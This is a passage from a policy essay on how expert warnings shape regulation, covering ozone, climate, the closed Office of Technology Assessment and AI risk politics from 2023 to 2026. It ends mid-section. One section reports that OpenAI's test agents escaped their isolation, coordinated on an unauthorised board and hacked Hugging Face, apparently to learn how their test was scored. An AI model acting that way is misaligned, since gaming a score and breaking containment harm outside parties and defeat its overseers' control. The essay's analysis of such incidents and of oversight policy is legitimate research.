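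Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica in spring had fallen by about 40%. In September 1987, thirteen years after the hypothesis, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999 and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase the main CFCs out completely.

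The ozone hole's role as a focusing event for the Montreal Protocol is disputed. When the protocol was signed, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs were causing the hole, and the decisive results from flights over Antarctica came out two weeks later. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later wrote that the hole had not driven the talks. It may still have made voters and ministers more willing to accept a deal.

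Haas's theory fits the difference between countries. Atmospheric scientists had good access to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the State Department and the United Nations Environment Programme, and the American government pressed for strong controls. Haas also points out that atmospheric scientists who worked for companies stuck to their scientific beliefs, even though this hurt their employers' immediate interests.

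But the economics were also unusually favourable. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits worth more than $3 trillion, mostly through fewer deaths from skin cancer. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, backed international limits in 1986. It hoped to sell substitutes, and an international rule would also bind its foreign competitors. An American president could have supported the treaty on economic grounds alone, but he would still have needed chemists, because nobody could detect the damage without their instruments and models.

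### Climate change

Scientists had a good estimate of carbon dioxide's effect on global temperature long before governments tried to limit emissions. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, concluded that doubling the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 3°C, with a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. Later research has narrowed the range but hardly changed the central figure.

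By the end of 1988, most of the conditions described in the two theories were in place for climate scientists. In June, during a severe drought and heatwave, James Hansen of NASA told a Senate committee that global warming had already begun. A conference in Toronto that month proposed cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. In November the United Nations set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, through which scientists report to governments and governments approve the summaries line by line.

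The rules that followed were much weaker than the ozone treaty. The 1992 climate convention contained no binding cuts. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol, adopted 18 years after Charney's report, required only industrialised countries to cut their emissions, by about 5% on average. A few months earlier, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew from it in 2011. The 2015 Paris Agreement requires each country to submit a plan but lets it choose its own target. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990.

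Scientific agreement did have some effect. The European Union has legally limited emissions from power stations and factories since 2005, and Britain adopted binding national targets in 2008. But these measures fall far short of the worldwide control that the ozone scientists achieved.

A few companies made most CFCs and could sell something else, whereas almost every industry in 1988 depended on coal, oil or gas. Leaders of countries that produced these fuels already knew their interests, so on Haas's theory they had less need of experts to explain them. Haas mentions John Ikenberry's study, in the same special issue, of how economists influenced the economic settlement after the Second World War. Ikenberry found that experts could agree only on matters outside political dispute.

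This explanation is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If researchers credit experts with every success and blame politics for every failure, no case could count against Haas. Kingdon's theory has the same weakness, because researchers can always say afterwards that the political will was missing. To avoid this, they would have to judge in advance how much a rule would cost and who could block it. The climate case does at least refute the simple view that governments will accept binding limits once experts agree and have a channel to officials.

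### What the four cases have in common

| Case | Technical claim | Who carried it | Rule that resulted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control | Missile defences can make a first strike more tempting | Physicists, economists, political scientists and lawyers | ABM Treaty, 1972 | 12 years from the 1960 summer study |
| Recombinant DNA | Altered bacteria might escape and spread disease | Molecular biologists | NIH guidelines, 1976 | 2 years from the 1974 letter |
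| Ozone layer | CFCs release chlorine that destroys ozone | Atmospheric chemists and environmental officials | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years from the 1974 hypothesis |
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide from fuel warms the planet | Climate scientists and an intergovernmental panel | Kyoto Protocol, 1997, for industrialised countries only | 18 years from the 1979 report |

The length of these delays depends on the starting date chosen. The climate delay could as easily be 101 years, counting from 1896, when the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide.

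In each successful case, the experts proposed a specific measure along with their warning, and powerful people had other reasons to accept it. The rule adopted fastest also needed the fewest people's consent. These patterns are plausible explanations, but the cases differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. For example, recombinant DNA research was cheaper to control than carbon dioxide emissions, but it also involved fewer countries and companies and had a single powerful funder.

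The cases also can't show how often technical warnings succeed, because researchers tend to write about famous warnings, which often turned out to be right and led to a rule. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research on Haas's idea had looked narrowly at groups of scientists, usually in single case studies.

Governments have handled many other warnings less well. A British factory inspector reported the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not complete its ban on asbestos until 1999. Governments can also act too readily, so speed alone is a poor measure of how well they respond. In early 1976, US health officials feared a deadly influenza epidemic after an outbreak at an army base, and President Ford announced a national vaccination programme within weeks. More than 40 million people received the vaccine and some developed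 a paralysing illness, but the epidemic never came.

A researcher could estimate how often governments act on technical warnings by listing every warning that a national academy of science issued in, say, 1975 and following each one for 30 years, including those that proved mistaken. This would show more about what usually happens to warnings than another study of the Montreal Protocol would, though it would still miss warnings that no academy endorsed.

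### What officials say gets in the way

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people, some of them very senior, from late 2019 through 2020. This let them ask officials directly about their thinking, which historians usually have to work out from documents. The sample included civil servants who worked for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, as well as people from campaign groups, other non-profits and companies. All had jobs related to the governance of AI or biotechnology, though not all worked directly on catastrophes.

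Nathan and Hyams began with contacts they trusted and asked them to suggest others. Each interview lasted 30 to 80 minutes and covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well current arrangements dealt with them, and the obstacles to dealing with them. They then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

Most participants had little confidence in existing arrangements, and several expected governments to act only after a disaster. In late 2019, shortly before Covid-19 spread, a senior epidemiologist compared pandemics to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and predicted that the world would take preparation seriously only after something had gone wrong.

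Participants blamed officials' incentives more than a lack of information. Public health agencies struggle to get steady funding for emergencies that may not happen this year. Staff at international organisations respond to their member states' instructions, the daily news and rival agencies that might get a bigger budget. One participant, who had moved from government research to a non-profit, compared legislators to single parents with three jobs, who have no time for anything beyond the next task. As a result, an agency can receive good advice that none of its staff have time to read.

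Competition between countries is harder to deal with. In an emergency, a government that makes a vaccine or another scarce product will feel obliged to serve its own citizens first. A country that regulates a technology strictly may also drive companies to places with looser rules.

Some obstacles were smaller and easier to remove. A health official who asks the finance ministry for money for "preparedness" may get nowhere because the two ministries have no shared definition of the word. One participant thought the phrase "global catastrophic risk" frightened senior leaders, and suggested the duller "tail end risk mitigation". Another described helping an aide to a member of Congress change a few words in a directive, which led to significant funding for ethics research, although the member reportedly neither understood the issue nor cared about it.

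These accounts give some support to both theories. The expectation that only a disaster will bring change resembles Kingdon's view of focusing events, and legislators' heavy workloads would explain why policy windows close quickly. Another participant said people can rarely make a difference once political positions have hardened. Haas would expect this, since leaders who have already chosen a side no longer look for an explanation.

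Nathan and Hyams conclude that some risks get too little attention almost by accident, and that officials could fix this with better language and procedures. They doubt the same methods would overcome military competition or the short-term pressures of elections. They think overcoming those would require politicians or voters to become much more aware of the danger. They compare the problem to climate policy, where many senior decision makers accept the science but still do not act decisively.

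The study interviewed only 16 people, recruited largely through personal contacts, so it can't show how common these views are among officials. Participants may have preferred to blame the system rather than their own offices. Nathan and Hyams noticed that hardly anyone proposed reforming the institution they worked for, and that nobody suggested new bodies unprompted, such as a commissioner for future generations, though the idea is popular among academics. The interviews also predate the surge of political interest in AI that began in 2023.

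### The office Congress closed

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to help members with technical disputes. Many members felt at the time that they depended too much on experts who worked for the president. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the office. It operated for more than 20 years and published around 750 studies. It had fewer than 200 staff and, towards the end, cost about $22 million a year.

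For a major study, OTA staff brought together an advisory panel of scientists, companies and campaigners. They then set out several options and what each would involve, without recommending one, unlike an epistemic community, which has its own policy aim. The office reported on genetic engineering in 1981 and on ways to reduce greenhouse gases in 1991. In 1988 it warned that a software error might cause President Reagan's proposed missile defence system to fail catastrophically in its first battle.

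Republicans won control of both houses in November 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending. Critics of OTA said its reports often arrived too late to affect a vote and repeated work that others could do. Some conservatives also resented its studies of missile defence. Congress stopped funding the office, and it closed in September 1995.

Congress lost a permanent staff who could study a technology before anyone had drafted a bill about it and then answer questions when a committee took it up. It also lost a source of technical advice that both parties controlled. Members could still turn to lobbyists, who explained the technology for free, and to the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending and opened a larger science and technology team in 2019.

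Nobody has measured how much worse American laws became because OTA closed. The climate case is a reason not to exaggerate the loss. In 1991 OTA gave Congress a detailed list of ways to cut emissions, but Congress imposed no limit on them in the four years before the office closed, because there was no majority for one.

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen the office by funding it. A House committee proposed $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out.

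## How AI risk entered politics, 2023 to 2026

British and American leaders began to talk publicly about catastrophic AI risk in 2023. By 2026 both governments had institutes that tested models, but neither country had a national law requiring developers to guard against a catastrophe.

### Britain's institute

On 24 May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The government's statement afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed, and journalists reported this as Downing Street's first acknowledgement that AI might threaten human survival. Researchers had raised the danger for years, but ministers found the warning harder to dismiss when it came from the heads of companies building the technology. The companies' involvement also made critics suspect that they wanted to shape the rules.

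In June Sunak chose Ian Hogarth to lead a new taskforce on advanced models. Hogarth was a technology investor who had recently published an essay about the race to build "God-like AI". In November the government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The 29 signatories of its declaration, including China, promised to identify shared risks and study them together (Rachovitsa, *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*), but they accepted no limits on what their companies could build.

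The delegates also played down the risk of losing control of AI. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that they discussed misuse, unexpected abilities, "rogue AI" and the effects of AI on society. They resolved to define decisions that nobody should hand to an AI system, but described existing systems as "relatively easily controlled". Their discussion of cyberattacks seems to have covered only threats from groups such as criminals and terrorists. CSIS points out that an argument about Chinese government hacking would have been awkward given the decision to invite China.

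Many civil rights and labour groups thought that the Bletchley summit neglected people AI was already harming. Most of the civil society organisations in London that week were not invited, so they met at the British Library. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, made the same criticism more politely, asking whether losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm was not "existential" for the patient.

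The result in Britain was the AI Safety Institute, the first state-backed body for evaluating the safety of advanced models. Seven more countries had set up their own within about two years. The British institute had money and good staff but no legal power to make companies share their models, so it negotiated access with developers.

In February 2025 Britain and the United States refused to sign the statement from the next summit, in Paris. Days later, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Rachovitsa sees this as a sharp turn away from safety. She notes that the institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials and dropped references to unequal outcomes. She thinks it now deals only with security, meaning protection against malicious people.

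She is right about bias and fairness, but she overstates her case on catastrophic risk. The institute still studies how to keep models under human control and tests whether they could help someone make a weapon. Ministers mostly dropped the harms Harris had complained about and kept the ones that had worried Hogarth. They had still given the institute no law to enforce by January 2026, when the House of Lords Library found no sign of the bill Labour had promised.

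### Orders and a moratorium in Washington

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order's definition of a dangerous model included, as one example, a model that could evade human control through deception, so the concern about loss of control had reached an official document.

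A president can issue or revoke an executive order without a vote in Congress. Donald Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. That June his administration kept the US AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Rachovitsa reports that the institute's parent agency told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the list of skills it expected of them.

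House Republicans then put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). People worried about catastrophe opposed the moratorium, as did Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and groups that campaign for children's safety online. Most of them wanted to protect state laws on matters such as deepfakes and fraud. Removing the moratorium also left California free to pass SB 53 less than three months later.

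The administration kept trying to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, sought comments on a statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute. Even so, the pressure may have worked in Colorado, which replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026 while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were suing over the original.

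Some state-level Republicans disagreed with the White House. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, said at a debate in December 2026 that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. He would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government, since they cross state lines, but he objected to a bill that would block some state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

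### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim was apparently to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

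Specialists had predicted this kind of behaviour. Amodei's boat had collected points instead of winning its race, and the agents attacked a real company while pursuing a test score. Politicians could no longer object that such behaviour appeared only in scenarios researchers had constructed.

This makes the attack a good candidate for a focusing event, but some of what people now connect with it had already begun. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft House bill on frontier AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Also in June, Trump set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026),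 by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that he was reacting to the models' hacking abilities.

The official investigations are mixed evidence too. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened one specifically about the breach. The FTC was also investigating several AI companies, and *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), from the law firm Baker Botts, links the growing pressure from federal agencies to the attack. But Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the incident. The attack may have added to that investigation but probably did not cause it.

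Trump's public position hardly moved. In mid-September he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as Axios reported at the time. Two weeks later, on 29 September, he and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- monitoring models during training and use for dangers such as biological weapons, and preventing them from hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways
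- an internal team to check that this monitoring works and fix any faults
- outside auditors
- an independent committee of the board to review the audits

The promise to prevent hacking covers almost exactly what had gone wrong in July. But the accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised "self-policing", and his vice president welcomed the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). So the administration accepted much of what safety specialists had recommended but did not make it a legal requirement.

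In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and gave it 120 days to report. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and a lawyer by training. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that at its first meeting the force asked the president's science advisers to examine cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last phrase seems to be a dull name for what Bletchley's delegates called rogue AI. An official whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed had recommended such wording because it doesn't frighten senior leaders.

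On 3 December officials met the companies again and set dates, which Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim to" meet by 31 January too. These dates make the promises easier to check. But companies hiring their own auditors is the same arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat, and the government announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

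Members of Congress had more ambitious plans. Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hawley and a Democratic colleague proposed making companies liable when their AI agents hack somebody. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

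Then in November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so we can't tell how many voters were thinking about catastrophe and how many about electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that electricity bills mattered a good deal.

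The election has probably changed the FRONTIER Act more than the attack did. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published the outline of a version that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it would also cover AI systems that help build their successors, and that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to assess the causes of AI malfunctions.

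None of this guarantees a law. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 and 67 votes, so the Democrats would need votes from up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

The attack therefore looks like a limited focusing event. It gave legislators a concrete case to write about and visibly influenced the accord. But the leading bill was already in draft, the president still opposed binding rules, and Congress had passed nothing by early December.

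### Which risks officials noticed

Most state politicians who studied AI before 2026 paid little attention to catastrophe. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 US states had set up committees on AI and that 18 had published reports between 2020 and 2025. The researchers recorded every risk each report mentioned, however briefly, and compared the results with a database of 65 research documents that classify AI risks.

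| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| AI working less well for some groups | 17% | 50% |

The 16% is three of the 18 reports. Migineishvili and colleagues give 13% at another point, which must be a mistake, since no whole number out of 18 gives that figure.

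The committees' purposes explain some of the gap. Eleven of the 18 wanted to help their state's economy and ten wanted to improve government services, so they had more reason to ask whether a chatbot would treat residents fairly than whether it might escape human control. The choice of witnesses may have mattered too. New Jersey's committee heard from 35 outsiders, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. The comparison is also a little unfair, since the research documents were included in the database because they list risks.

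What a state committee left out of its report was a poor guide to what the state did next. Illinois's report did not mention AI pursuing its own goals, yet Illinois later required audits of frontier developers. The California report in the sample dates from 2023 and concerns generative AI. In California, the warning reached the law through the 2025 expert report behind SB 53, which the study did not include.

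European specialists also put other problems first. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) invited 203 people to join a panel on European AI governance, and 29 took part between April and June 2024. They were mostly academics, policymakers and think tank staff. The panel answered two rounds of questions, the second based on the results of the first.

In the first round, 22 members each chose up to three of the most prominent risks for democratic societies. Twelve chose the concentration of power in AI companies, ten chose disinformation and related problems, and five chose the safety and security of advanced AI. Existential risk was not an option. Several members wrote that they worried more about near- and medium-term risks, but nobody asked the whole panel to compare these with existential risk. Asking about democratic societies also makes answers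 about power and disinformation more likely.

Members seemed more concerned about advanced AI in other answers than in those votes. When they ranked five governance priorities, testing advanced models and restricting their development tied for second. Members were much less keen on making frontier risks the main focus of international cooperation.

The panel was also sceptical of letting industry regulate itself, the approach the White House later chose. In the second round, 80% of respondents disagreed that the European Union should keep relying on self-regulation. One member said it had already failed in Britain, where developers had promised early access to their models for testing but had not provided it.

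### Rivalry with China

Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, asks why experts on AI safety failed to gain lasting influence in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. He finds that they had many features of Haas's epistemic communities, but argues that competition between the two powers sidelined them anyway. American officials were receptive to them under Biden, then returned to deploying AI for strategic advantage. The Chinese state supported AI ethics principles and gave experts a place in its institutions, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

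The events of 2026 give this some support. Staying ahead of China is a large part of Trump's case against restrictions, and RedState describes the Super Intelligence Force's task as containing the technology without losing that lead. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report on the December meeting, Trump does not share the fear that AI could escape human control.

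But rivalry has also helped some safety policies. The chip controls are the strictest American limit on access to advanced AI, and Congress would probably not have supported them without fear of China. Rivalry has not prevented all cooperation either. Around the time of the Paris summit, Chinese institutions formed a counterpart to the safety institutes, and Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) expect the new body's handling of geopolitical tensions to shape how people discuss frontier risks in China and abroad. In September 2026 the White House announced that it had agreed with China on a channel for discussing AI incidents.

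American policy has not consistently followed the logic of rivalry with China either. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to records that a Republican committee chairman released. A government concerned only with outpacing China probably would not have approved these sales. Lobbying and hopes of export revenue are more likely explanations.

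Kalish also mentions political fragmentation and pressure for deregulation, which could have defeated the experts even if China had no AI industry. Comparing two rival powers can't separate these causes from the rivalry itself, because both countries were competing throughout. Britain is a useful third case because it is not racing for supremacy. Its experts won a well-funded institute but no law.

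So Kalish's verdict still holds for binding federal law, although his explanation looks incomplete. If the new Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act while competition with China continues, that explanation will be very hard to defend.

### A community and its critics

Haas assumed that experts would persuade governments because people recognised their knowledge. Critics of the AI safety community question where its knowledge comes from. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* credits Ahmed and co-authors with describing the culture behind much current AI research and policy. They argue that several overlapping groups merged into one community. These include supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and of longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a moral priority.

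Ahmed and co-authors studied how this community recruits people and produces its ideas. Online forums and career advisers bring in newcomers, who may start in a student group and end up at an AI company. Members forecast when powerful AI will arrive, publish research on making it safe, and run competitions with cash prizes. In 2022 the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many of these activities through a foundation that closed when his exchange collapsed. The community's ideas survived the loss of funding because members already had jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations.

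The critics object that the community's moral beliefs and its factual claims support each other, and that it draws attention away from well-documented harms such as discrimination. Some also think it has cut itself off from useful criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, researchers avoided academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths.

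One reply is that a claim can be true whatever the philosophy or funding of the people who make it. Atmospheric chemists also shared values, and Haas counted shared values as part of what defines an epistemic community. Ahmed and co-authors show how the ideas spread, which helps in judging whether the community might be repeating its own mistakes, but it doesn't settle whether a model will escape its developers' control.

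The attack on Hugging Face helps the community on this point. People can object to 700 agents breaking into a company without caring about the distant future, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. But the attack does not establish that AI could cause human extinction, and the investigators were not complete outsiders. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and belongs to the network that Ahmed and co-authors describe.

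The criticism that the movement is too narrow has held up better. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a technical community focused on extinction raised the alarm before building a coalition with broad appeal. The community's largest victory in Congress, the defeat of the moratorium, depended on governors and children's groups who mostly opposed it for other reasons. In 2026, many voters who cared about AI were worried about data centres near their homes.

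## What moves legislators to act on AI

People who want a law on AI have to decide what to present to legislators who know little about the subject. Technical specialists tend to assume they should present evidence. Political scientists have tested that assumption on American state legislators, and a British campaign has spent two years trying its own approach with members of Parliament.

### Stories and fact sheets

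In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy for their study *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. Each email invited legislators to a webinar that December. They wrote six versions of the email and randomly assigned one to each office.

Some offices got a story, and others got expert information with a fact sheet. The comparison group got only a description of the think tank and a link to its website. Each of these came in two framings, one about economic and international competition and one about ethics. A competition story described the rivalry between the United States and China, and an ethics story described Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition system.

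Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked through to the material, or signed up for the webinar or attended it. They had registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards. Compared with the plain email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. The ethical framing did as well as the economic one, and Schiff and Schiff report the same for both parties.

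These percentages are relative gains, so their practical size depends on how many offices would have responded anyway. A 34% gain means about one more office in 100 if 3 would have responded to a plain email, and about ten more if 30 would have. The comparison group also had less reason to click, since a think tank's website is less interesting than a story about a wrongful arrest. Some of the gain may therefore reflect curiosity about the link, which is useful to a campaigner but doesn't mean anyone changed their mind.

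Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Schiff and Schiff point out that this makes campaigning difficult, because the legislatures with the least access to information may need it most and are the hardest to reach. The example stories were about rivalry with China and a mistaken arrest, so the experiment is weak evidence of how legislators would respond to a warning about human extinction.

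### From a click to a vote

An aide can open a link in a few seconds without telling the legislator, and an opponent of regulation may click to find out what the other side is planning. Supporting a bill is a bigger step because it puts the legislator's name on a public record that colleagues, donors and voters can see. A field experiment on bills about military veterans came closer to measuring this kind of public support.

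For *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer worked as an intern in a state legislature he does not name, for the veterans' caucus, an informal group of legislators who share an interest in veterans' issues. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and briefed 76 legislators one at a time, each on four bills chosen at random. For each bill, he brought a short report on the current law, the problem, the proposed solution and the cost. One bill would have stopped officer-training courses from using up a student's entitlement to a state scholarship, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. He told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

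The 76 legislators and 16 bills make 1,216 pairs, of which 304 involved a briefing. Zelizer checked how often legislators cosponsored a bill, which means publicly adding their name to it. They did so in 41 of the 304 pairs with a briefing (13.5%) and 74 of the 912 without one (8.1%). Since the briefings were assigned at random, they probably caused most of this difference of 5.4 percentage points. The data are compatible with an effect of about 1 to 10 points.

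Briefings could also turn legislators against a bill. One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, which Zelizer's briefing covered. The sponsor corrected the error before the vote, but support was still 17 points lower among legislators who had been briefed on the bill than among those who had not, 93% of whom voted for it. Only about 19 legislators heard this briefing, so the gap amounts to roughly three people. It still suggests that circulating a bad first draft can do lasting damage to a campaign.

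Legislators also influenced one another. Using this experiment and a repeat the following year, Zelizer studied legislators who had not been briefed on a bill but shared an office with someone who had. The indirect effect was nearly 80% as large as the effect of a briefing, though only for bills that reached a vote of the full chamber. In a third experiment, new members from both parties discussed randomly chosen bills as a group. The discussions raised cosponsorship most among members of the party opposite the bill's sponsor. This result is encouraging for the new cross-party caucus on AI safety in the US House, if its members meet and discuss bills.

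Campaigning on AI is much harder than campaigning on veterans' issues. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, so nobody was giving legislators a competing account. Few politicians want to oppose veterans, and only one of the 16 bills received any votes against it. Legislators could also treat a caucus intern as a neutral colleague, but they would be unwise to treat a campaigner or a company lobbyist that way.

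Zelizer also found that information had the most effect on legislators whose general politics already inclined them towards a bill, and did little to win over the others. A good briefing on AI audits might therefore help a sympathetic legislator decide to sign on to a bill without changing the mind of one who opposes business regulation.

### Before the parties took sides

The number of sympathetic legislators depends partly on whether AI has become a partisan issue. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed state legislators for *How New Issues Become Polarized* between late 2021 and early 2022, when AI was mostly not yet partisan. They invited 7,355 legislators, and 129 from 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%. Respondents were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, and Republicans were somewhat over-represented.

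About 65% of respondents thought it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Respondents disagreed more about how to regulate AI and about particular uses of it.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to lighter oversight | 67% | 38% |
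| Risks outweigh benefits for personalised recommendations, such as on social media | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits for police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits for autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Jacobson and colleagues studied four state laws passed between 2019 and 2022 to see how these attitudes worked out in practice. In Idaho, a Republican proposed requiring proof that software used to assess defendants before trial was free of bias. Opponents called the claim of racial bias speculative. He dropped that requirement but kept one that let the public inspect how the software worked, and the bill passed unanimously. The trade association for bail insurers had helped draft the bill because courts that relied on the software might release more people without bail. An industry that fears losing business to AI can be a useful ally for people who want to regulate AI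 for other reasons.

In 2019, Illinois passed a bipartisan law requiring employers to tell applicants if AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment requiring certain employers to report the race of applicants and hires. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote after ten insurance associations took one side and 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups took the other. No academics testified. The next year, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans voted for it.

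Jacobson and colleagues suggest that academic witnesses helped. This fits their survey, in which both parties were willing to consult academics on specific questions. But the first of the two Colorado bills put duties on a well-organised private industry, while the second mainly restricted police forces and schools. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of the witnesses from the effect of whom each bill regulated.

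They think agreement has been getting harder to reach as companies lobby more effectively and legislators move from disclosure rules to stronger ones. They base this on the later cases and national events rather than a second survey, so they can't say how far legislators' opinions have shifted. Events in Congress in 2026 were less partisan than their account suggests, since Republicans and Democrats worked together on the FRONTIER Act and on liability for AI agents.

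If Jacobson and colleagues are right about what divides the parties, legislators should find it easier to agree on catastrophic risk than on racial bias, because Democrats and Republicans have no long-standing disagreement about it. But remedies such as compulsory audits and a power to suspend work on a model are formal regulation, which most Republicans in the survey did not prefer.

### What Congress picks up from the public

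Campaigners can also try to reach legislators through the public. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for signs that this works, using messages on Twitter (now X) from 2017 to 2019. He collected 4.9 million public messages with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, along with 5,773 articles in the *New York Times*. He sorted them by whether they mentioned innovation, ethics (including safety) or international competition, and a message could fall into more than one group.

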